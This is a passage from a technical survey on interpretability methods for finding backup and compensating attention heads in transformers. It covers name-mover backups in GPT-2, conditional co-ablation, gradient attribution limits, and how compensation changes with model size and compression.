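Rushing and Nanda tentatively explain compensation with the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds an estimate of the next token, and each layer reduces the error in that estimate. When a task is needed, such as copying a name, an early component writes a signal for it to the stream. Several later heads can respond to this signal. The first to respond performs the task and writes a second signal marking it as complete, so the others do little. If an investigator removes that head, the first signal remains in the stream without a completion signal, so a later head performs the task.

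Some evidence fits this picture. A model forms its prediction gradually across its layers, and the prediction stays fairly accurate even without the last layer. Rushing and Nanda also looked for completion signals by adding a head's output to the stream that the same head reads and running the model again. In GPT-2 medium, this reduced the direct effect of head 21.1, as expected if the head's output signals that the work is done. But it increased the direct effect of other heads, and some heads showed a mixture of both responses.

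Head 21.1's direct effect fell further as the head received more of its own output. A completion signal can thus act by degrees, which makes it harder to tell whether compensation is switched on or always present. Such a signal would lower a later head's contribution a little when it was weak and a lot when it was strong, so the later head would look like a counterweight.

Rushing and Nanda also give evidence against the hypothesis. They found no apparent substitutes for previous-token or induction heads, although later results cast doubt on this for induction heads. Some circuits also depend on steps in a fixed order. In the name task, one group of heads must steer attention away from the repeated name before the name movers act, so a much later head can't easily replace them. Rushing and Nanda conclude that many heads may not work iteratively. The hypothesis may therefore explain the name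 movers' backups but not compensation in general.

### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Compensation might also be useful outside ablation experiments, because real prompts contain typos, missing words and transcription errors. If a component normally detects a certain word and that word is missing, later layers lose the component's usual contribution, much as they do after an ablation.

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained two small transformers, with attention heads but no MLPs, to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The training sequences contained no errors. They then blanked out or replaced some of the numbers, and the larger model still gave the right continuation half of the time with 40 per cent of the positions corrupted. After further training on moderately corrupted sequences, it reached the same accuracy with 90 per cent corrupted and did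 not perform measurably worse on clean sequences.

To trace the recovery, the researchers ran the model on a corrupted sequence and, at selected positions, replaced its activations with those from the clean sequence. In the ten-layer model's first layer, restoring a corrupted position changed the correct token's logit about twenty times as much as restoring an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring corrupted positions had almost no effect, and restoring uncorrupted positions had more. In the last layers, nearly all the effect came from restoring the position where the model makes its prediction. The same shift from corrupted to uncorrupted positions appeared in pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

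Recovery also tended to succeed when the model responded almost linearly to the corruption. As the researchers moved an internal state from its clean value to its corrupted one, the logit deviated from a straight-line prediction about eight times as much in failed cases as in successful ones. The counterweights' straight-line relationships also hold only within a limited range, but the two experiments measure different things.

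The small models are evidence against the idea that training produces recovery because recovery is useful. Their training data contained no corrupted sequences, so training could not have rewarded the ability to handle them. The idea remains possible for large language models, because their training text does contain errors.

Garg and Beck treat recovery from corrupted inputs as related to self-repair but distinct from it. One reason to distinguish them is that the input itself may be redundant. A sequence that rises by two still shows its rule when several numbers are missing, so a model can continue it without any component replacing another.

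They also removed four, six or all eight heads from one layer at a time, and accuracy on corrupted sequences hardly fell on average. They infer that recovery doesn't depend on the heads of any single layer. Compensation makes this kind of test unreliable, since the remaining layers may have compensated for the missing heads. A stronger test of the link would hold a known counterweight or backup head at its normal output while the model processes a corrupted prompt, and check whether the model recovers less often.

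## Finding components that single ablations miss

When either of two components, A and B, can produce a behaviour alone, removing just one changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda compare backups of this kind to an OR gate. If the behaviour counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, removing A or B alone causes a loss of 0, and removing both causes a loss of 1. The interaction, which is the joint loss minus the sum of the separate losses, is therefore 1 − (0 + 0) = 1. Single ablations miss this because they would also give two zeros if neither component did anything.

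In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add the ADDER gate, which sums its inputs, to the OR and AND gates. The table shows each gate with two inputs. The last column shows the result of restoring only input A in a run where neither input carries the right signal.

| Gate | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction | Gain from restoring A |
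| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| ADDER (half each) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A positive interaction is the usual sign of redundancy, while a negative one suggests that the components depend on each other, so losing the second does little further harm once the first is gone.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that ablation relies on a counterfactual idea of causation, in which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. In a standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, and also without Billy's, so by this definition neither throw caused the breakage. Philosophers knew of such cases,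 which they call overdetermination, long before anyone ablated a neural network.

In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, because the backup does little while the primary component is working. He thinks preemption is easier to discover than overdetermination, since an investigator can remove the components she already knows about and see which others become important. With overdetermination, she may have no known component to start from. He also suggests that ordinary ablation will find the primary component, but this is true only if the backup is incomplete. With a perfect backup, ablating either component alone would leave the output unchanged.

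Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same output, their contributions usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. A year later, Edin and colleagues reported a redistribution of attention that comes close to being an example of simultaneous overdetermination.

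Mueller argues that the components single ablations miss may not be random. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will systematically miss the components that store the more redundant kinds. This possible bias is a reason not to accept a few missed components in exchange for a quick search.

### Removing signals and restoring them

Heimersheim and Nanda observed that restoring the inputs of an OR gate one at a time finds both of them. Chen and colleagues generalize this to circuit searches. Searches that remove signals from an ordinary run, as most existing methods do, can recover complete AND and ADDER gates, but not complete OR gates. Searches that restore signals to a run on an altered prompt can recover complete OR and ADDER gates, but not complete AND gates.

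A removal search's procedure determines how much of an OR gate it misses. A greedy search tests connections in turn and permanently discards any that seem unnecessary. If it tests A first, it discards A because B is still there, then keeps B because A is gone. The search therefore finds half of the gate, and the order of testing determines which half. Chen and colleagues cite this kind of incompleteness as one reason circuit searches produce different results on different runs.

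They solve this by running both kinds of search and comparing the results. Connections that only the removal search finds belong to AND gates, connections that only the restoration search finds belong to OR gates, and connections that both find belong to ADDER gates. This works only if the two searches are equally strict. If the restoration search has a higher threshold, it may miss one input of an ADDER gate, which the comparison would then assign to an AND gate. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined several backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths with different, necessary functions.

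Restoration works less well for a preempted backup because it copies the backup's output from the ordinary run, in which the primary component suppresses it. For example, head 10.6 contributes only 0.07 logits to the margin in the ordinary run of the name task, so inserting its ordinary output elsewhere would directly add only about that much. Mueller recommends the stronger test of injecting high activations into inactive components. This could reveal what a dormant backup can do at the chosen strength, but it wouldn't show that the model ever uses the component that way.

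Other components escape detection because they affect a later component without much affecting the output. For example, researchers had found a circuit for continuing numbered lists in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. It included a direction in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence. The circuit didn't show how the model computed that direction, because the search had kept only parts that changed the final prediction. Mueller later repeated the search but measured the activation of the layer 3 direction instead of the prediction. He found directions in the first layer that detect particular numbers, followed by some that detect runs of numbers and others that detect increasing runs.

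When a changed component has no direct effect on the logits, an analyst can use the same approach by measuring whether it changes what later components do. But almost everything in a network affects something downstream, and Mueller warns that keeping every such local effect would make the circuit too large to interpret.

### Gradient estimates and cancellation

Testing components one at a time takes at least one run per component. Attribution patching (AtP) estimates all their effects from one run and one backward pass, which calculates the rate at which the logit changes with each component's output. To estimate the effect of setting an output to zero, AtP multiplies that rate by the output's current value.

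AtP's estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate as an input is reduced to zero. An OR gate breaks this assumption because a small change to either input has no effect while the other is present. Both rates are therefore zero, and AtP misses both inputs. According to Chen and colleagues, gradient estimates based on removal cannot find any part of an OR gate, whereas a greedy search finds half of it.

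A rate can also be zero because two effects cancel. Suppose a component directly raises a logit by 1, and two later layers respond by lowering it by 0.5 each. The net rate is zero despite the component's large direct effect. AtP*, which Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues introduced in 2024, includes a correction for this called GradDrop. *Conditional Co-Ablation* implements GradDrop by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, each time ignoring effects that pass through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. Ignoring either of the two opposing layers gives an estimate of 0.5, and ignoring an uninvolved layer gives 0. GradDrop averages the absolute values of these estimates, so the component gets a score above zero.

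This makes GradDrop suitable for finding components whose contributions later layers erase. It is less suitable for finding dormant backups because it changes only how the rates are calculated. Every component keeps its ordinary value, so the name movers still suppress their backups. AtP* has a separate correction for attention heads that put nearly all their weight on one position, and Edin and colleagues' method corrects for redistribution within a head.

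### Why a dormant backup can look irrelevant

*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that better calculations of this kind can't solve the problem in general. The proof covers scores based on three measurements of a single component in the intact model: its activation, the rate at which the output changes with that activation, and the effect of removing it alone. A dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same values for all three, and any such score is then the same for both.

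The proof constructs an example. Let q be 1 while the primary components are present and 0 after their removal. A backup, b, has activation a, which is normally 1. An irrelevant component, n, also has an activation of 1. The output is

output = q + (1 − q) × a

While the primary components are present, q is 1 and the formula multiplies the backup's activation by zero, so the output is 1 whatever that activation is. Removing them sets q to 0, so the output equals the backup's activation. Component n doesn't appear in the formula.

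| Measurement | Backup b | Irrelevant n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation in the intact model | 1 | 1 |
| Rate of change of the output, intact model | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from removing it, intact model | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from removing it after the primary components | 1 | 0 |

Only the last row distinguishes the two, and measuring it requires removing the primary components.

This result applies only to a backup that is completely dormant in the intact model, whereas real backups usually contribute a little. It also doesn't cover measurements that relate one component to another, or the weights and attention patterns that determine what a component responds to. An investigator may therefore find clues to a backup without removing anything, but can't count on finding them in the three standard measurements.

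### Conditional co-ablation

The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures each component twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a primary set that the investigator chooses. A candidate's score is

score = E(effect of removing it after the primary set) − E(effect of removing it from the intact model)

Each effect is a list of logit changes, one for every token in the vocabulary. E reduces the list to its variance, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, and the method then averages this over prompts. If a removal lowers every logit by 1, the variance is zero, as it should be, because the probabilities don't change. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the removal lowers only the first token's logit by 1, the average change is −0.9 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. The investigator doesn't need to specify the right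 answer, so the method can detect effects on tokens she had not thought to check.

The subtraction removes the importance a candidate already had, so a head that matters equally with and without the name movers scores zero. A head that mainly suppresses the name movers' answer, such as 10.7, should score below zero, because it has less to suppress once they are ablated. The components at the top of the ranking are therefore those that contribute more after the ablation. An investigator who also wants to find components that suppress less should check the bottom of the ranking.

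The score is also biased toward components that were already active, because variance involves squares. An effect that grows in size from 0.5 to 0.6 raises its square by 0.11, while one that grows from 0 to 0.3 raises it by only 0.09, even though the second component looks much more like a dormant backup. Using the ratio of the two values of E instead of their difference avoids this bias, but the ratio becomes unstable when the intact effect is close to zero.

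The method also avoids having to test every combination of a candidate with the primary components. Suppose the primary set has two members, s and t. The change in the effect of removing candidate u, before E turns it into a size, is

change = I(u, s) + I(u, t) + I(u, s, t)

The three-way interaction I(u, s, t) is the loss from removing u, s and t together, minus their separate losses and the pairwise interactions I(u, s), I(u, t) and I(s, t). If any one of the three is enough to produce a behaviour, removing one or two causes no loss, so the separate losses and pairwise interactions are all zero. Removing all three causes a loss of 1, so I(u, s, t) is 1. Testing only pairs would miss this redundancy, but removing s and t together and then u reveals it.

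The same identity holds for a primary set of any size, with one term for every combination of the candidate with primary components. It is true by definition for any model, so it is not evidence about how models work. It gives the sum of these terms with little computation, but it doesn't give the individual terms, and terms of opposite sign can cancel in the sum.

GPT-2 small has 141 candidate heads for the name task besides the three name movers. The method needs 283 runs in addition to the ordinary one, two for each candidate and one with only the name movers removed. Testing the pairwise interactions separately takes 567 runs. Scoring with 48 prompts on one graphics processor took about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads.

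### Finding the name movers' backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* tested several rankings of attention heads by how high they placed the eight documented backup name movers. The measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head outside those eight. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Basis of the ranking | ROC-AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
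| AtP, intact model | 0.650 |
| AtP* with GradDrop, intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation (difference between the two effects) | 0.941 |
| Same comparison, as a ratio | 0.984 |
| Output size varies with that of the name movers, intact model | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name, intact model | 0.96 |

Removing the name movers helps, but most of the improvement comes from comparing the model before and after the removal. This comparison also improves gradient methods. Subtracting a head's AtP* score in the intact model from its score after the removal gives 0.938, almost the same as conditional co-ablation. This version needs backward passes and a chosen output measure, but the number of passes depends on the number of layers, not heads. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so it would need about 64 forward and 64 backward passes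 instead of roughly 2,000 forward passes.

Pairwise interactions alone reach 0.927, so interactions among three or more heads seem to matter little in this circuit. The method's ability to capture them therefore gives it little practical advantage here.

The last two rows of the table show that the intact model contains clues. They don't contradict the proof, because one test compares each head with the name movers and the other uses attention patterns. The attention test also works only if the investigator knows that backups should attend to the right name, which she wouldn't know for an unfamiliar behaviour.

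Even with a score of 0.941, many of the top-ranked heads are not documented backups. The candidates include 133 such heads, so a documented backup that outranks 94 per cent of them still ranks below about eight. Only four of the top eight heads were documented backups, and only six of the top twenty. Some of the others may be unlisted backups like 11.1 and 11.6. On the separate list of five heads that includes those two, the method scored 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablations.

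They also checked whether any sufficiently damaging removal would expose the same heads. They sampled 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in average depth and in how much their removal lowered the margin and changed the overall output. Using these as the primary set gave an average score of only 0.40, below chance. Removing other heads from the name task's circuit also worked less well, scoring 0.69 for the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name and 0.36 for the induction heads. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

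The method still scored 0.909 when the researchers considered only the last three layers, which contain all eight backups, so it does more than favour late heads. Holding the normalisation factors at their ordinary values raised the final score from 0.941 to 0.983, so the result does not depend on rescaling by normalisation either. With the factors held, the backups kept about 80 per cent of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from around zero to below zero. If normalisation is left free to respond, some heads may therefore appear to gain importance merely because the model has rescaled them. Changing the replacement value mattered less, with scores of 0.941 for zero, 0.974 for mean and 0.961 for resample ablation.

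When the researchers reduced the name movers' whole output in steps of one quarter, the backups' average importance grew by nearly the same amount at each step. This is evidence against a single threshold at which all the backups switch on.

### Whether these heads carry the repair

A head could become more important after a removal without helping to compensate for it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore repeated its freezing test on the method's top eight heads, removing the name movers while holding these heads at the outputs they had in the intact model. Freezing them lowered the margin by another 0.90, compared with 0.57 for freezing the documented backups. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

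A larger fall in the margin doesn't mean a better list of backups. Freezing the top eight heads from AtP* lowered the margin by 1.36, although none was a documented backup. Freezing the heads whose output varied most closely with the name movers' lowered it by 1.97. Some of these large effects may come from heads that suppress the right name less when the name movers no longer support it. If an investigator freezes such a head, for example 10.7, it keeps suppressing the name at full strength. Another ranking, based on changes in direct contributions, repeatedly included 10.7 in its top eight, and freezing those heads lowered the margin by 1.62. The freezing test shows that the heads' response affects the output, but it can't distinguish a backup taking over from a suppressor weakening.

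The researchers then tested whether removing the name movers and the eight heads they had selected had the same effect as removing the name movers and the documented backups. The margins differed by 0.99, which is large when the documented removal lowers the margin by only 1.30, although the researchers describe the match as close. With eight random heads in place of the selected ones, the difference was 1.24. The match was better across the whole output. The KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical, was 0.17 for the selected heads and 0.47 for random ones.

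The selected heads also made the circuit more complete. Without the backup name movers, the circuit's response to losing the name movers differed from the full model's by 0.47 logits. Adding the selected heads reduced this gap to 0.24, slightly below the documented circuit's 0.30, while adding random heads instead gave a gap of 0.50.

Evidence from other circuits is weaker. Twelve tests, including those on induction heads, froze one head at a time. The correlation between a head's score and the resulting loss was positive in eleven of them but averaged only 0.12 across all twelve. Heads with higher scores therefore tend to compensate more, but the score is a poor predictor of how much a particular head compensates.

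The researchers also used the method to choose further heads in the eight models outside the GPT-2 family whose strongest induction heads had been removed. The chosen heads contributed more to continuing repeated sequences than random heads did in all eight models, but more than the next strongest induction heads in only five. Someone who already knows what kind of head to look for may do nearly as well by taking the next few heads of that kind.

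### Testing many combinations at once

Conditional co-ablation starts from one chosen primary set. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) introduces a method that tests many combinations without needing a known set. The method works on parts of the weights, so it can separate functions that share a head or a layer.

One method splits each of a transformer's weight matrices into a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one direction in the input and writes along one direction in the output. A second network estimates how important each piece is for each token, from 0 to 1. The aim is to label as few pieces as possible important, while keeping the model's output almost unchanged when any combination of the others is removed. The rule covers every combination, not just the removal of all the unimportant pieces together, because some pieces cancel each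 other out. If two pieces push the output in opposite directions by the same amount, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both count as important.

To choose how much of a piece to keep, the method uses

kept fraction = g + (1 − g) × r

where g is the estimated importance and r is a number between 0 and 1. An importance of 1 keeps the whole piece whatever the value of r. An importance of 0 allows the method to keep any fraction of it, including none. With an importance of 0.4 and an r of 0.5, it keeps 70 per cent.

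During training, the method picks some values of r at random and penalises the decomposition if the output changes. Random choices can miss rare but damaging combinations. If the output fails only when ten particular pieces are all missing, and each test independently keeps or removes each piece with equal probability, only one test in 1,024 will remove all ten on average. The method therefore adds an adversary, a search that adjusts the values of r step by step to change the output as much as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues found that, without an adversary in training, such a search could make a decomposed model's predictions worse than random guessing.

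When applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the method produced about 10,000 pieces in regular use, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token. The result was only partly robust, because ablating some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces still destroys the model's predictions. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320.

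Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because an adversary free to remove any combination of parts can create problems that no realistic change to the model would cause. Suppose 100 inactive parts each add a little noise to a logit, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01, so that the total is zero. An adversary can remove the fifty negative parts and leave a total of +0.5, although no single part matters. The researchers haven't settled how much robustness is enough, but they suggest considering which combinations someone would realistically remove, and on which inputs.

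The method can also label a redundant piece unimportant. If A and B form an OR gate and the method labels both unimportant, an adversary can remove both and expose the error. If it labels A important, the output survives the loss of B. Because the method is also pushed to label as few pieces important as possible, it tends to leave B labelled unimportant. An importance of zero therefore means that a piece is dispensable while the important pieces remain. The piece may become necessary if fine-tuning or an ablation removes one of them.

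So far, the method has worked only at a small scale. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying it to the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, but they have not yet done so. This would make the method directly useful for model diffing.

### The costs and false alarms of joint ablation

Conditional co-ablation requires knowing the primary set, and an imprecise guess weakens the result. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* added one unrelated head to the three name movers in the primary set, the score fell from 0.941 to 0.92, and with four unrelated heads it fell to 0.74.

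An analyst studying a changed component can use it as the primary set, remove it, and look for parts that become more important. This works if the changed component normally carries out the behaviour and others can replace it. If it is a dormant backup, removing it has little effect and leaves the other components nothing to compensate for. She must then guess which components it might replace, remove them, and check whether the changed component becomes more important. This guess is much easier if she knows what the behaviour is and which heads normally carry it out.

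Trying every combination is practical only for very small sets. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. Llama 3.1 8B has 523,776 pairs. At the speed that *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports for single heads, testing those pairs would take about 26 hours, and testing every set of three about a year. Including neurons in the search makes it impossible to test every combination. Mueller suggests a greedy search over sets as a compromise. Mueller also suggests using more varied prompts, since two components that look redundant on narrow data may behave differently on other data.

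Joint ablations can also suggest redundancy where none exists. Suppose the right answer leads by 1 logit and two components each contribute 0.6 to that lead. Removing either one leaves a lead of 0.4, so the answer stays correct, but removing both puts the right answer 0.2 behind. The separate losses in accuracy are zero and the joint loss is complete, as with an OR gate. The losses in logits are 0.6, 0.6 and 1.2, so the interaction is zero. Each component keeps the answer correct when the other is removed, but neither takes over the other's function. Measuring logits as well as accuracy distinguishes this case from compensation.

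Removing a large set of components causes a different problem, because it may damage the model in general. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examined circuits for six tasks, including addition, the name task and science questions, in five models. Each circuit consisted of the heads and MLP layers that ranked in the top 10 per cent on at least half of a task's examples. The researchers removed each task's circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks. For circuits found with one gradient method, removing a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. With a second gradient method, the difference was 5.4 points.

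The circuits overlapped heavily. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, all six shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers. Removing a task's circuit generally did more damage than removing a random set with the same size and mix of components, so an analyst who compared it only with random sets would have concluded that the circuit was specific to that task. Also removing sets that matter for other tasks would test that conclusion. This test is more informative with smaller units. With circuits made of individual neurons, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's circuit.

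If a changed component seems harmless when removed alone but the model fails when it is removed together with fifty others, the fifty may have caused the failure by themselves. To test for an interaction, the analyst needs to compare the loss from removing all fifty-one components with the loss from removing only the fifty, then repeat the comparison with an unchanged component of similar size in place of the changed one. The comparison with eleven random heads in the name task was a similar check.

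Even a carefully controlled joint ablation can put the model in a state that no input produces. Mueller describes a pair of neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle. Replacing both activations with their averages moves the pair to the centre of the circle. Replacing more components can break more relationships like this one. An investigator can keep the replaced components consistent with one another by taking all the replacements from one run on an altered prompt, but they may still conflict with the components she doesn't replace.

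## When a masked component carries weight

A changed component that makes no difference in an analyst's tests may start to matter once the model is in use, because users send it kinds of text the tests didn't cover, engineers may compress it to make it cheaper to run, and someone may train it again.

In each case, the evidence has to distinguish masking from general fragility. When the part that covers for a masked component fails, that component should become more important, but similar components should not.

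### Other inputs

Rushing and Nanda saw backup heads moving names on general text in an undamaged model, so general fragility can't explain this behavior, but they don't report how often it happened. The model may not depend on these heads even when they are active, since other heads may write the same name. Testing this would require removing the backups on the texts where they move names.

The backup heads also moved names when given the earlier residual stream that the name movers read. This is weaker evidence because the intervention is drastic. Rushing and Nanda point out that it is equivalent to zero-ablating every head and MLP layer in between.

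A changed component that seems inactive on an analyst's test prompts may be active on other text, and a rare trigger is easy to miss. Suppose a component matters once in every 10,000 tokens on average, at random places. A test set of 10,000 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such place, and a set of 30,000 still has a 5 per cent chance. Even when the trigger appears, averaging can hide the effect. If removing the component lowers a logit by 2 on one token in 10,000, the average reduction is 0.0002.

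It helps to search a large body of text for the places where the component's output is strongest and ablate it there. Rushing and Nanda searched by direct effect, but searching by output size can also find components that act only through later layers.

### Failure of the primary heads

The name task provides the clearest evidence that a hidden part can take effect when specific other parts fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed GPT-2 small's three name movers one after another and measured, at each stage, the extra loss from removing a documented backup. This loss averaged 0.046 logits with all three name movers in place, then 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102 after one, two and three were removed. For randomly chosen heads, the extra loss stayed between 0.009 and 0.017.

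Most random heads have little to do with names, so the researchers also made a stricter comparison. Using only the intact model, they picked five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but normally contribute little. They compared these with heads from the same layers whose removal had a similar effect in the intact model. Once the name movers were gone, removing one of the five lowered the margin by 0.20 logits on average, while removing a comparison head raised it by 0.06. If losing the name movers had only made the model more fragile in general, both groups would have become more important.

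The comparison heads' outputs had also grown, by 9 per cent compared with 16 per cent for the five heads. Growth in a head's output after an ablation therefore doesn't prove that the head is a backup.

### How damage uses up suppression

Engineers compress models by quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision, or by pruning, which removes parts. They usually judge the result by benchmark scores, which show only the damage that the rest of the network hasn't offset. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* separates the damage from the compensation, using the name task. It first finds the heads that retrieve the right name, much like GPT-2 small's name movers, and calls them retrieval heads. It then damages the strongest of them and accounts for the fall in the margin between the two names:

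fall in margin = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lose. R is the suppression that copy-suppression heads stop applying, B is the change in what all other heads and MLP layers contribute, and N is the effect of the final normalisation. The equation holds by definition, because N is defined as the remainder after the other terms.

In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of compensation. Of this, 0.51 came from other heads and MLP layers, and 0.32 came from weaker suppression. As the researchers removed more heads, the average margin stayed positive even after the total lost contribution exceeded the original margin.

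A head that suppresses less can compensate only by as much as it was suppressing to begin with. The researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. As the remaining retrieval heads contributed less, the other components contributed more and copy suppression weakened, until hardly any was left by the tenth removal.

In the intact model, copy suppression lowers the right name's margin by about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the normal margin. Suppose each retrieval head contributes 0.3 logits, and each removal reduces suppression by the same amount until none is left. The first three removals wouldn't change the margin. The fourth would eliminate the remaining 0.2 logits of suppression and lower the margin by 0.1, and each later removal would lower it by the full 0.3 unless something else compensated. How important a head looks would therefore depend on how many others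 were removed before it.

Here, the remaining retrieval heads begin to matter. They contributed all along, but as each one was removed, suppression fell and hid the loss. Since a few identified heads account for this fall, it is better evidence of masking than of general fragility.

The Pythia backups are harder to interpret. In another test, the researchers removed the retrieval heads' output from the input of selected later heads but left it available to the rest of the model. The copy-suppression heads suppressed less, but the backups' contribution barely changed or fell slightly. The backups had contributed more when the retrieval heads were removed entirely, so they seem to respond to wider changes in the computation. An analyst therefore can't rely on direct connections between components to identify which ones compensate for each other.

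### Smaller and larger models

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. Removing the same number of heads does different amounts of damage in each model, so the researchers instead aimed to remove a contribution of about 0.8 logits from each. They chose the heads using 1,000 prompts and measured the effects on 2,000 new ones. The last column of the table shows the result of repeating the test with the copy-suppression heads and the main compensating heads held at their normal outputs.

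| Parameters | Contribution lost | Suppression released | Gain from other heads | Fall in margin | Fall with responses blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
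| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models recovered slightly more than they had lost, so their margins rose. In the three larger models, between 54 and 68 per cent of the loss reached the output. The paper concludes that larger models offset a smaller share of comparable damage, but in the table compensation seems to drop between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters rather than decline steadily. There is also only one model of each size, and others trained separately might compensate by different amounts.

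The source of the compensation also differs between models. Weaker suppression provided most of it in the smallest model and almost none in the next two, where other heads replaced the lost contribution. In the 1-billion-parameter model, one of these heads accounted for at least 90 per cent of their positive response.

The larger models still have heads whose response protects the answer. In the 12-billion-parameter model, all the other heads together gained only 0.07 logits, but when the researchers held 34 of the responding heads at their normal outputs, the fall in the margin grew from 0.58 to 0.88. A small net response therefore doesn't rule out compensation. The researchers suggest that some heads' gains may cancel against other heads' losses, but they haven't tested this.

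Damage also spread in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. With the responses blocked, its margin fell by 1.77 logits, twice what the damaged heads had contributed. Other components must have done worse without those heads, so the total fall partly reflects fragility.

The researchers suggest that smaller models have more suppression because they favour the right name too strongly at first and then correct for it. They estimated the margin from the residual stream after each layer. In the four smaller models, the margin rose above its final value and then fell back, while in the two largest it was highest at the end. But when they compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the other name, the average score peaked at the last layer in all six models. Whether this explanation holds therefore depends on which comparison matters for how the model forms its answer.

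### Quantised and pruned models

Quantisation leaves the damaged heads running, so it is closer to what happens to a model in use. The researchers reduced the retrieval heads' weights to 4-bit precision, which allows at most 16 levels. In Pythia-410M, where they deliberately used a poor rounding method, the ten strongest retrieval heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the margin fell by only 0.54.

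They then used a better rounding method to compare models of different sizes, aiming for a lost contribution of 0.5 logits. In Pythia, the share of the loss that reached the margin rose from 55 per cent in the smallest model to 91 per cent in the largest, though not steadily. In OPT, it rose from 41 per cent at 125 million parameters to 98 per cent at 6.7 billion. The kind of damage also seems to matter. When the researchers removed heads from Pythia-410M until it had lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution, the model recovered all of the loss, but it recovered less than half after quantisation.

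The researchers pruned half of the eligible heads in each Pythia model, using both ordinary random sets and "unlucky" sets that happened to include many of the top retrieval heads. With the unlucky sets, the models compensated for part of the loss, but larger models compensated less. With ordinary sets, compensation varied around zero without a clear trend. Removing half the heads takes away many possible backups and disturbs much else, so we can't use the pruning results to separate the loss of hidden support from general fragility.

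Both kinds of compression left the copy-suppression heads intact, but ordinary compression might damage them too. Weakening a suppressing head would at first raise the margin, but it would leave less suppression to release when a retrieval head failed. The study also simulated the quantisation and covers only the name task.

Even so, the results are a reason not to use tests on a small model to predict how well a large one will tolerate compression. An analyst who judges a changed component harmless in the full-precision model should repeat the test on the compressed version that users will receive.

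### Removing a capability

Redundancy also makes it harder to remove an ability from a model. Removing only the components that normally provide the ability may leave it almost intact, so the backups must be removed too. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested this by removing GPT-2 small's name movers together with eight other heads, chosen in different ways. It measured how often the right name still had the higher logit, and how much the model's predictions on unrelated text changed, using KL divergence.

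| Heads removed with the name movers | Right name ahead | Change on unrelated text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documented backups | 71% | 0.09 |
| Top eight by conditional co-ablation | 78% | 0.14 |
| Next eight in the same ranking | 55% | 0.86 |
| Top eight by AtP* | 18% | 0.47 |

Removing the heads chosen by AtP* left the model right 18 per cent of the time. A model that had only lost the ability to choose between the two names would be right about half the time, so this one still distinguishes them but usually picks the wrong one. The removal also changed its predictions on unrelated text about five times as much as removing the documented backups did. Removing the next eight heads in the co-ablation ranking brought the model close to chance, but changed its predictions on unrelated text even more. This looks more like general damage than the removal of one ability.

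Conditional co-ablation disturbed the model less on unrelated text than removing random heads, which gave a divergence of 0.24. However, the model still preferred the right name in most prompts, so the method is better at finding parts that take over from the name movers than at completely removing the ability to choose the right name.

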